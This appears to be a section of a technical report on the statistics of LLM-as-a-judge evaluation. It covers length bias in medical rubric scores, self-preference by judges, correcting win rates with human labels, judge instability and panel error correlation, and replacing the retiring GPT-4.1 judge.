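### Longer answers can meet more criteria

Longer answers can score higher on a rubric even if the grader makes no mistakes, because an answer with 600 words can mention more symptoms, warnings and next steps than one with 200, and so meet more criteria. This differs from the problem in pairwise comparison, where a judge may favor longer text for its length alone. Negative criteria limit the advantage of length only if the extra text contains an error that the physicians anticipated.

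*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) examined length outside medicine, using six judges. Among answers to the same question, length correlated with score at 0.60 to 0.74. But a model family averaging about 230 characters per answer had nearly the same average score as one averaging about 520 (0.875 and 0.868). This suggests that the judges rewarded the content of the longer answers, not their length. These answers were much shorter than typical medical advice, which has more room for extra points.

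OpenAI introduced a length adjustment with HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark of 525 tasks based on conversations with clinicians. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which presents a medical model, gives the formula:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000),$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters. With $c = 2.94 \times 10^{-5}$, every 1,000 characters above 2,000 cost 2.9 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points. The report also adjusts scores on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original benchmark, where the cost is 7.8 points per 1,000 characters.

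The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B, a medical model, has an adjusted score of 25.3 with answers averaging about 4,100 characters, while GPT-5.6 Sol has 41.2 with answers averaging about 1,700. Without the adjustment, KMed-31B would score roughly 41.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 38.9, putting KMed-31B ahead by about 3 points instead of behind by 16.

Which ranking is fairer depends on whether KMed-31B's extra text helps the reader, which the formula doesn't measure. It subtracts as many points for a repeated sentence as for an equally long warning that could save someone's life. In *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of several cooperating AI agents, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, because they left out content that the criteria required. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters scored 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000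 scored 0.71. The developers then instructed the system to write less, which reduced its average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. If the shorter answers met the same criteria, the formula alone would add 4.7 points.

### A new grader for HealthBench Professional

*When Rubrics Fail* reports that HealthBench Professional also uses a different grader, GPT-5.4 at the low reasoning setting, while the original HealthBench still uses GPT-4.1.

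GPT-5.4 again graded its own answers alongside those of others. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's, lists scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for the base model, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.7 for answers written by physicians. The base model's lead over Claude is 1.1 points, less than the 2.6 points that GPT-5 added to its own lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Pombal and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.4 may have a different bias, but a lead this small is weak evidence that its answers are better. Self-preference affects the 10.9-point gap between the two GPT-5.4 systems less, provided the grader favours both about equally.

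A stricter new grader can also lower every score. Hisada and colleagues compared nine grader set-ups with verdicts physicians had agreed on after review. All nine gave lower scores than the physicians, by 4.6 points for Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning and 21.9 points for GPT-6.1-Sol. The same answers would therefore score about 17 points lower when graded by GPT-6.1-Sol than by Qwen3.8-27B. The comparison did not include GPT-4.1, so researchers can't use these figures to convert its old HealthBench scores into scores from a newer grader.

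## Checking and correcting win rates with human labels

Researchers were checking LLM judges against people two years before GPT-4.1 appeared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the DPO method of preference training and used GPT-4 to test it on summarising Reddit posts. The paper mainly compared DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a separate reward model.

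Rafailov and colleagues showed GPT-4 two summaries of each post in random order and asked which one better summarised the most important points. With this simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers wrote a second prompt that also asked it to penalise unimportant details and described a good summary as precise and concise.

They then ran a human study to see which prompt gave judgments closer to people's choices. The analysis covers 24 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, who each compared 25 pairs of summaries. The study compared three policies with PPO at temperature 0, PPO's best setting: a model with only supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and PPO at temperature 1, where random sampling made the summaries worse.

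| | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate according to people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 agrees with people, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 agrees with people, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
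| People agree with each other | 65% | – | 87% |

DPO lost to PPO when the judge was given the simple prompt, but won when it was given the concise prompt and when people did the judging. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results. Without the human study, that choice would have looked suspicious because it favored their own method.

The volunteers had answered the simple question, which doesn't mention concision, so the concise prompt didn't match their instructions more closely. It probably worked because it offset GPT-4's bias toward length. It also worked unevenly, leaving the supervised model's win rate 11 points too low, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

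### How high agreement can hide a one-sided error

On the DPO pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, whichever prompt it used. Agreement was slightly higher with the simple prompt, 70% against 67%. A team that looked only at agreement might have picked the simple prompt, even though its win rate was 11 points away from the human win rate and the other prompt's was 4 points away.

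To see how this can happen, let $u$ be the share of judgments where people chose DPO and GPT-4 chose PPO, and $o$ the share where it was the other way round. Then

$$\text{agreement} = 1-(u+o), \qquad \text{error in the win rate} = o-u.$$

With the simple prompt, $u+o$ is 30% and $o-u$ is −11 points, so GPT-4 wrongly rejected DPO on 20.5% of judgments and wrongly chose it on 9.5%. With the concise prompt, the figures are 18.5% and 14.5%. GPT-4 made slightly more errors with the concise prompt, but more of them cancelled out, which reduced the net error to −4 points.

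The supervised model fared worst. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 disagreed with people on 23% of the judgments involving this model, and about 19.5 of those 23 points went against the model. Its win rate was therefore 16 points too low, even though GPT-4 agreed with people more often on this model (77%) than on DPO (70%).

Two volunteers from the same group may disagree on 35% of pairs, but neither is more likely to favour DPO, so on average they give it the same win rate. Their disagreements add noise to the win rate, and this noise shrinks as the sample grows. But a judge that disagrees with people just as often could err in the same direction every time, which would put its win rate off by 35 points. Human-level agreement is therefore weak support for a win rate, and researchers should also report the win rates that people and the judge give on the same pairs.

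### Correcting with the judge's hit rates

Suppose GPT-4.1 gives a new policy B a win rate of $p$ over an older policy A, and people have labelled a sample of the pairs. Let $s$ be how often the judge picks B when people prefer B, and $t$ how often it picks A when people prefer A. If B's true win rate is $\theta$, the judge picks B in two ways, by recognising B's wins and by missing A's:

$$p = s\,\theta + (1-t)(1-\theta).$$

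Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected win rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p+t-1}{s+t-1}.$$

With $p = 0.60$, $s = 0.9$ and $t = 0.7$, the corrected rate is $0.30/0.60 = 0.50$. The policies are tied, but the judge gives B a 60% win rate because it misses A's wins three times as often as B's.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that an imperfect judge overstates low win rates and understates high ones. With the hit rates above, the judge overstates true win rates below 75% and understates those above it. Differences between policies are also multiplied by $s+t-1$, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 12.

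"True" here means only that people preferred the answer, so a correction based on human labels can't remove mistakes that people and the judge share. For example, one question in the dialogue data of Rafailov and colleagues was "what is 7 plus 2". The dataset's preferred answer was "11", and GPT-4 chose it over a rambling DPO answer that contained the correct sum.

The hit rates come from a limited number of labels, so they add uncertainty of their own. If $n$ is the number of judged prompts, and $m_B$ and $m_A$ are the numbers of labelled pairs that people gave to B and to A, the variance is approximately

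$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{(s+t-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_B} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_A}\right].$$

In the example, suppose the judge has compared answers to 2,000 prompts and people have labelled another 200, with their votes split evenly between the two policies. The corrected win rate then has a margin of error of 9.6 points either way. Counting only the 200 human votes would give a smaller margin of 6.9 points. Even unlimited verdicts from the judge would reduce the corrected rate's margin only to 8.9 points.

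### GPT-4.1 in the test by Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues tested which judges are accurate enough for this correction to beat a plain count of the human labels. They compared seven judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, on pairs where one answer came from Alpaca-13B, an early open model. The judges included GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and Claude Opus 4.6. None was accurate enough, although the stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the task was to estimate GPT-4's win rate, so a judge's usefulness also depends on the answers being compared.

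They also tested whether the correction helps rank six older models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. In each of 100 random splits, they used some of the human-labelled pairs to measure the judge's hit rates and the rest to estimate win rates. The table shows how often the estimated ranking exactly matched the one from human votes.

| Judge | Share of pairs used to measure hit rates | Raw win rates | Corrected win rates |
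|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

With few labels, the correction made GPT-4.1's ranking much worse. The raw win rates were biased but mostly kept the models in the right order, and the correction removed a small bias but added a lot of noise. With four times as many labels, the correction helped. The raw result in that test fell from 86% to 61% because fewer pairs were left for estimating the win rates.

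This result supports using GPT-4.1 to judge models that differ greatly in quality. The six models' human win rates ranged from 21% to 85%, and the closest two were almost 6 points apart, so the test is a poor guide to closer comparisons, such as between two fine-tuned versions of one model.

### Measuring the hit rates for each policy

Labels from an earlier project may not be suitable for correcting a new win rate, because how often a judge correctly identifies wins and losses depends on which policies' answers it compares. If a judge is biased toward answers with headings, it will rarely miss a win by a policy that uses many of them, but will often count that policy's losses as wins.

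Suppose B and C each truly win 50% of comparisons with baseline A. The judge favors B's style, so for B $s$ is 0.9 and $t$ is 0.7, and its measured win rate is 60%. For C, both hit rates are 0.8, and the measured win rate is 50%, which is correct. If the team pools its labels, the average hit rates are 0.85 and 0.75, and the formula gives 58.3% for B and 41.7% for C. The false gap between the policies grows from 10 points to almost 17. The pooled correction widens the gap to offset shrinkage from the judge's errors, but this gap came entirely from the judge's bias. Using each policy's own hit rates gives 50% for both.

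*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing one set of hit rates between policies without justification. It recommends reporting the difference between the policies' values of $J = s+t-1$, because a large difference is a strong warning against sharing. A small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because policies with the same $J$ can have different $s$ and $t$. In the example, $J$ is 0.6 for both B and C, so researchers need to compare $s$ and $t$ separately.

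Researchers can also let the hit rates vary with the answer. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring them separately for short and long answers, correcting within each group and combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate, which can also allow for differences between groups of answers. Unlike the length regression used by AlpacaEval, these methods measure the judge's errors on long answers, so they can keep a preference for length that people share. But they require enough human labels in each group.

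### Adding the average difference between people and the judge

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for scientific data in general, where a few measurements are reliable and a machine-learning model can predict the rest. Prediction-powered inference gives valid confidence intervals without using hit rates or assuming anything about how the model makes its predictions.

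For a win rate, the judge scores a large set of unlabelled prompts, and both people and the judge score a smaller set. The average difference between people and the judge on the smaller set then corrects the judge's result on the larger one:

$$\hat{W} = \bar{J}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(\bar{H}_{\text{labelled}} - \bar{J}_{\text{labelled}}\right),$$

where $\bar{J}$ is the judge's average score for the policy and $\bar{H}$ is the average score from people. Suppose the judge gives the policy 0.60 on 2,000 unlabelled prompts. On 200 other prompts, people give it 0.49 and the judge gives it 0.61. The corrected win rate is $0.60 + (0.49 - 0.61) = 0.48$.

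The method also handles ties easily, by counting each as half a point. The two-outcome hit-rate formula can't include ties, and extending it to three outcomes requires estimating the probability of each verdict for each human label, which takes more human-labeled comparisons.

To find the margin of error, we also need to know how often the judge and people disagree. Suppose there are no ties and they disagree on 30% of the labelled prompts. The difference between their scores is then 1 or −1 on those prompts and 0 elsewhere, which gives it a variance of $0.30 - 0.12^2 = 0.286$. The standard error of the corrected rate is

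$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{2000} + \frac{0.286}{200}} \approx 0.039,$$

so the interval runs from 40.3% to 55.7%. The human labels alone would have given 49%, with an interval from 42.1% to 55.9%. Adding 2,000 verdicts has made the estimate less precise, because the difference between two noisy scores varies more than the human score does. In a nearly even contest, the basic method beats the human labels alone only if the judge agrees with people on more than about three-quarters of prompts.

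The remedy is to give the judge less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) presents the general formula:

$$\hat{W}_\lambda = \lambda\,\bar{J}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(\bar{H}_{\text{labelled}} - \lambda\,\bar{J}_{\text{labelled}}\right).$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, the judge has no effect, and when $\lambda$ is 1, the estimate is the same as in the basic method. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and with the best $\lambda$ it is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. The best $\lambda$ depends on how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the human ones. In the example, the correlation is about 0.41 and the best $\lambda$ is about 0.39, which gives a win rate of 48.6% and an interval from 42.2% to 55.0%. Without the judge, people would have had to label about 237 prompts to match this precision.

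Judging all 2,200 prompts once costs $22, at one cent per verdict. The verdicts are worth 37 extra human labels, at about 60 cents each, which is useful but far from enough to replace the 200 human labels.

Unlike the hit-rate correction, prediction-powered inference needs labelled prompts that are typical of the full set. Suppose the judge has hit rates of 0.9 and 0.7, and the policy truly wins 50% of the full set but only 25% of the labelled prompts, perhaps because the team labelled unusually hard ones. The judge's win rate is 60% on the full set and 45% on the labelled prompts. The basic method subtracts the 20-point error on the labelled prompts from 60% and estimates 40%, while the hit-rate formula still gives 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer hit rates for this reason. Teams that can choose their labelled prompts at random avoid this problem.

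### What a judge is worth in human labels

We can compare the methods by how many human labels alone would give as precise an estimate as the 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts. The table assumes that the true win rate is 50%, that the judge is equally accurate whichever policy wins, and that it can give unlimited verdicts on unlabelled prompts.

| Judge agrees with people | Hit-rate correction | Prediction-powered, full weight | Prediction-powered, best weight |
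|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38 | 167 | 238 |
| 80% | 113 | 250 | 313 |
| 85% | 192 | 333 | 392 |
| 90% | 356 | 500 | 556 |
| 95% | 853 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

The last column is always 200 higher than the hit-rate column because the hit-rate correction uses the human labels only to grade the judge. It leaves out their direct evidence about the win rate, which is worth exactly 200 labels. The negative result for Chatbot Arena therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from using the judge, since a judge can fail to beat the human labels by itself and still add information to them.

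How much a judge adds to human labels depends mainly on how often it agrees with people. GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time on MT-bench, and a judge with that rate would nearly double the value of the labels. On closely matched models, GPT-4's agreement was about 70%, which would add less than a fifth. Judges are therefore least helpful for comparing similar policies, where a team most needs extra precision.

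Disagreement between people also limits the gain. In the DPO study, two volunteers agreed on 65% of pairs, so their votes had a correlation of about 0.28. Even a judge that estimated exactly what share of people would prefer each summary couldn't predict a single vote well. By the same calculation, combining such a judge with 200 labels, at one vote per pair, would give only about as much precision as 280 labels alone.

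Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. At best, 200 human labels combined with any number of judge verdicts give an estimate as precise as 400 human labels alone. The savings in their experiments were smaller. The limit is most relevant to new policies that may be better than GPT-4.1, because an older judge may be unable to recognise their improvements.

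### Testing whether one calibration fits every policy

Labelling a new sample for every policy is expensive. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) suggest learning one correction from a single policy's answers, then using a smaller sample from each of the other policies to test whether the correction still works.

Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-4.1 family, as the judge to score answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much as the judge, stood in for human labellers. The researchers fitted a curve that converts the judge's score for an answer into the score GPT-5 would probably give, optionally taking the answer's length into account. They then applied the curve to all the answers and averaged the results for each policy.

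The 95% intervals around the raw scores never contained GPT-5's average, but after the correction about 95% of them did. The ranking improved less, with 90.9% of policy pairs in the right order using raw scores, 91.8% using the basic correction, and 94.4% using the correction with length. With GPT-5 labels for only 5% of 1,000 prompts, about 90% of the remaining variance came from uncertainty in the curve, so more verdicts from the cheap judge would hardly have helped.

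To test the curve on another policy, they compared its predictions with GPT-5's actual scores on a sample of that policy's answers. If the curve fits, the average difference should be zero. They fitted the curve on answers from Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on four other policies:

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, different random seed | Passed |
| Same model, different system prompt | Passed |
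| Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model | Passed |
| A policy told to give poor, confusing answers | Failed, overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend reporting no absolute score for a policy that fails, unless the team fits a new curve for it. They say that the unhelpful policy still ranked last, and they give its corrected score as about 0.48, against about 0.75 for the others. But 0.48 is probably the score before the correction, which subtracted 0.31. Otherwise the uncorrected score would have been 0.79, the highest of all.

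The test clearly caught a deliberately bad policy, but most teams face harder cases. A correction learned from another policy is most likely to fail on policies trained on a judge's scores or on answers from the judge's family, and the test included no such policies. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano are also both OpenAI models, so the test could not reveal any preference they share. In a separate experiment that used unit tests to determine the correct verdicts on code, GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by 6.5 points even after calibration.

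A small sample can also miss a bias large enough to decide a close comparison. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. If the judge agrees with people on 70% of prompts, as in the earlier example, a win-rate test with 200 labels would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 5-point bias, and one with 50 labels about a one-in-eight chance. Raising the chance to 80% would take roughly 650 labels, which would be enough to estimate the win rate to within 4 points without any judge.

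Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with the hit-rate correction, using 9,999 pairs from Chatbot Arena and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The average value of $J$ was 0.41, so the hit-rate formula multiplied errors by about 2.4. The hit-rate correction had a margin of error of 13.6 points, against 1.5 for their method. Part of the advantage comes from using the judge's graded scores, which show how confident it is, instead of only its choice of winner. The advantage was smaller in a related test, where the typical error was 3.2 points for the hit-rate correction and 0.9 for their method. But when the labelled sample contained 30% wins instead of the true 51%, their method was off by 14 points, while the hit-rate correction was off by less than one.

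### Labelling a close comparison

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that when two policies are nearly tied, even a small leftover bias can make the worse one appear to win. It recommends that researchers report whether a result is corrected, how many labels they used, whether the policies share a correction, and which sources of randomness the interval covers. For instance, an interval that covers only the choice of prompts leaves out the uncertainty in the judge's hit rates.

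A team with a limited budget can also get more from its labels by having people compare two policies directly instead of comparing each with a baseline. Suppose the team has 400 labels to find out whether policy B is better than policy C. If people compare each policy with the baseline on a separate set of 200 prompts, the difference between the two win rates has a margin of error of about 9.8 points. If they compare B's answers directly with C's on all 400 prompts, the margin for B's win rate is about 4.9 points. When both policies are close to the baseline in quality, B's direct win rate should differ from 50% by about as much as the two baseline win rates differ from each other, so the direct comparison is twice as precise.

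## Scoring again with another judge, and the withdrawal of GPT-4.1

Human labels remain useful after a team changes its judge, which every user of GPT-4.1 will soon have to do. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 will stop accepting ordinary API requests on 14 January 2027. The recommended replacement is gpt-6-luna, a newer model.

OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, along with GPT-4o and two smaller models, but did not change the API at that time (OpenAI, 2026). Evaluation scripts use the API, so GPT-4.1 could still be used as a judge.

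OpenAI gave GPT-4.1's API users three months' notice, although it promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after the shutdown, but a public benchmark can't rely on that.

OpenAI is also shutting down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on the same day as GPT-4.1, and GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 on 11 December 2026. Many published measurements of judge bias concern these models, and most researchers will be unable to repeat them. OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna to users of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano as well as GPT-4.1, so the recommendation is general advice to developers and isn't evidence that gpt-6-luna judges as GPT-4.1 did.

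### What saved records still allow

After the shutdown, a team can still reanalyse the verdicts it has saved. It can recalculate error bars, add style control or fit a new Bradley–Terry model. It can also have people label the saved answers and work out GPT-4.1's hit rates from the old verdicts. A table of win rates isn't enough for this, because these analyses require the individual verdicts, with the prompts, the answers and the order in which the judge saw them.

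Without special access, a team can't get new verdicts from GPT-4.1 once it is withdrawn. A policy trained in February 2027 can't get a GPT-4.1 score on Arena-Hard v2.0, and a team that judged its pairs in only one order can't have them judged again in the other. Researchers also can't run new experiments to measure GPT-4.1's own preferences, such as the markdown test on Soumik's pairs or the column test for family preference.

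Teams that keep their records in OpenAI's Evals tool have less time, because OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for 30 November 2026.

### How often a judge contradicts itself

Two judges may disagree because they have different preferences or because one of them gave an unstable verdict. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this instability by asking GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times. For each of 29 questions, the pair had one answer from GPT-4o mini and one from GPT-4o. The flip rate is the share of trials in which the judge's verdict differs from its most common one on that question.

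| Judge | Average flip rate, temperature 1 | Average flip rate, temperature 0 | Highest for one question, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% | 2.8% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.9% | 7.9% | 56% |

A flip rate can exceed 50% because the judge may also declare a tie. Flip rates varied widely between questions. At temperature 1, GPT-4.1 mini never changed its verdict on 10 of the 29 questions, but had a flip rate above 20% on eight. At temperature 0, where Yagubyan ran only 10 trials per question, the model still changed its verdict on seven.

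These rates may be higher than in most evaluations, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. They also include some position bias, since the order of the answers varied at random between trials. But position bias should also cause flips at temperature 0, and GPT-4o mini rarely flipped there, so most of its flips at temperature 1 were probably due to chance. This is less clear for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan didn't test the full GPT-4.1.

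Unstable verdicts distort a win rate less than a bias does. Yagubyan estimates that about 14 outcomes in a 100-question benchmark would be wrong in any single run, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If a judge had a 14% flip rate on each of 500 prompts, the win rate would vary between runs by about 3 points on either side of its average. The usual standard error already includes this noise, whereas a bias remains however many times the judge repeats the comparison.

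Repeating the comparison can therefore help separate random variation from real differences between the judges. Yagubyan compared the judges' majority verdicts over 50 trials, which removes most of the random variation, and the judges still disagreed on 7 of the 29 questions. On three of those, GPT-4.1 mini declared a tie where GPT-4o mini picked a winner. Most of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between the judges, although 50 trials may be too few to settle the closest questions.

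The wording of the judge prompt also matters. A second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests. A team that changes its judge and its prompt at the same time won't know which change moved the scores.

### Moving to a new judge

Before switching models, OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on both the old and new ones and compare outputs, speed and cost. For a judge, the most important thing to compare is each policy's win rate. The team gives the new judge the same prompt and saved answers, with each pair shown in both orders, and compares the win rates with GPT-4.1's.

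Suppose a team has tested four policies against one baseline on 500 prompts:

| Policy | Win rate with GPT-4.1 | Win rate with the new judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 51% | −9 |
| B | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| C | 50% | 41% | −9 |
| D | 48% | 50% | +2 |

The win rates of A, B and C fell without changing order, which could happen if the new judge favors the baseline's answers more than GPT-4.1 did. But that would also have lowered D to about 39%, and D instead rose from last place to second. At least one judge must treat D's answers differently from the other policies' answers, so people should compare a sample of them. A team that looked only at the average change, a drop of about 6 points, would have missed D's rise.

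Some of the change in win rates between judges will be noise. If the judges pick different winners on a quarter of the prompts, the change in one policy's win rate has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Two runs of the same judge would disagree on 24% of prompts if it had a 14% flip rate on every prompt, so disagreement on a quarter of them doesn't prove that the judges have different preferences. A second run of GPT-4.1 on the same pairs would show how much disagreement to expect from chance, but the team has to do it before the model is shut down.

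If the team has already saved GPT-4.1's verdicts, it can finish the comparison later, because only the new judge still needs to run. In the weeks before GPT-4.1 is withdrawn, it is better to use the model for policies it hasn't judged, missing swapped comparisons and the second run.

The team should then report the new win rates in a separate table, under the new judge's name. Converting the old scores by adding a constant would put D in the wrong place. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) similarly warn in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that each judge's verdicts produce their own Elo scale, so a rating from one judge can't simply be subtracted from another's. To compare a new policy with an old one, the team can have the new judge score the saved answers of both.

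GPT-4.1's hit rates don't apply to the new judge, but the team can calculate the new judge's hit rates without collecting more human labels. If people labelled 200 pairs to check GPT-4.1, the new judge can compare the same 200 pairs, and the team can check its choices against the existing labels.

### A second judge as a control

A second judge is also a useful check when the first isn't about to be withdrawn. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, used one in a benchmark of whether chatbots treat users differently by sex, race or religion. Each question has versions that differ in only one of these attributes. For example, a male and a female company founder ask for the same email about dividing shares. GPT-5 mini compared a model's answers to the versions and rated how biased they were.

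GPT-5 was one of the nine models in the test, so GPT-5 mini might have been lenient towards it. To check, Staab and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 re-rate all the answers to the questions about sex. The differences between the judges were small and went in both directions about equally often. GPT-5 mini gave GPT-5 slightly lower bias ratings than Claude did, but it also did so for Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI. This suggests that Claude was a little stricter in general, not that GPT-5 mini favoured its own family.

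The check covers ratings for one attribute, so it doesn't show that the two judges would produce the same win rates. Staab and colleagues also compared GPT-5 mini's ratings with those of 47 people, who rated summaries of the answers. The judge's ratings differed from a person's about as much as two people's ratings differed from each other.

A second judge can also fail to settle the question, as it did for Raychev and colleagues. They trained Qwen3 models as judges, some that gave only a verdict and others that reasoned first, and used the judges' preferences to train story-writing policies. In seven of eight settings, a separate, fixed Qwen3 judge gave the higher peak rating to the policy trained with a verdict-only judge.

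They also used a larger Qwen3 model as a second judge, on 80 pairs of stories from two of those settings. It preferred the verdict-only policies in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%. Those policies won 17 of 40 pairs in one setting and 25 of 40 in the other. This is too little data to tell which kind of policy the second judge prefers.

The result suggests that the advantage was smaller under the second judge than under the first. The first judge's ratings imply win rates of about 69% and 82% in the two settings, which together would be about 60 wins in 80. Those ratings were also uncertain, and Raychev and colleagues had used them to pick each policy's best version, which may have exaggerated the gap.

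A useful check on a close comparison needs far more pairs. A team needs about 780 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. Judging them in both orders would cost about $16 at a cent per verdict.

Both judges were also Qwen3 models, so even a clear result could have reflected a shared preference. Neither could detect how repetitive the stories had become, because each saw only one story from each policy at a time. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only policy's best version opened with the same line.

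### When judges make the same mistakes

A second judge's agreement is stronger evidence when that judge would be unlikely to agree if the first were wrong. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its new policy is better and a 50% chance that GPT-4.1 merely favors its style. Suppose also that a second judge would confirm the win 90% of the time if the policy is better. If the win comes from style, a judge with different preferences would confirm it 20% of the time, and one with similar preferences 80% of the time. Agreement from the judge with different preferences would then raise the chance that the policy is better to 82%, while agreement from the one with similar preferences would raise it only to 53%.

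In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not GPT-4.1. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

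The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between its judges' errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

With this correlation, any number of judges would count as at most $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent votes, whereas nine judges with unrelated errors would count as nine. Adding a second judge raises the count from 1 to 1.44, while the last four of the nine together add only 0.22.

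Even when all nine judges gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The correct answer was defined as the label most people chose, so some of these errors may be fair readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes.

Kohli found a similar result on RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers and the better one is known. The nine judges together were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

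In the sentence test, choosing judges from different developers reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly on average, from 0.44 for the two OpenAI judges to 0.39. The correlation between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was higher, at 0.59, so a Claude judge isn't necessarily an independent check on an OpenAI one.

Verga and colleagues had argued for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Kohli reports that their panels of smaller models from different families outperformed single large judges across six datasets. Kohli sees no conflict, because Verga's team compared panels with the average individual judge, not the best one. A team usually can't tell which judge is best without known answers or human labels, so a panel may still be safer than a single judge.

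Averaging a panel's votes doesn't remove a shared mistake that favours one policy, and a panel can also make a result look more certain than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. In repeated samples of 100 pairs of answers, a test that treated every judge's vote as separate evidence gave a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each pair counted once. The team should average the judges' votes on each prompt before calculating the standard error, as with the two verdicts from a position swap.

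Using a panel doesn't solve the problem of losing a judge either. If a provider retires one member, the remaining judges form a different panel, and Awuni and colleagues found that a panel's composition can change many of its verdicts. A team that saves each judge's verdicts separately can drop the retired model's verdicts and recalculate every earlier win rate from the rest.
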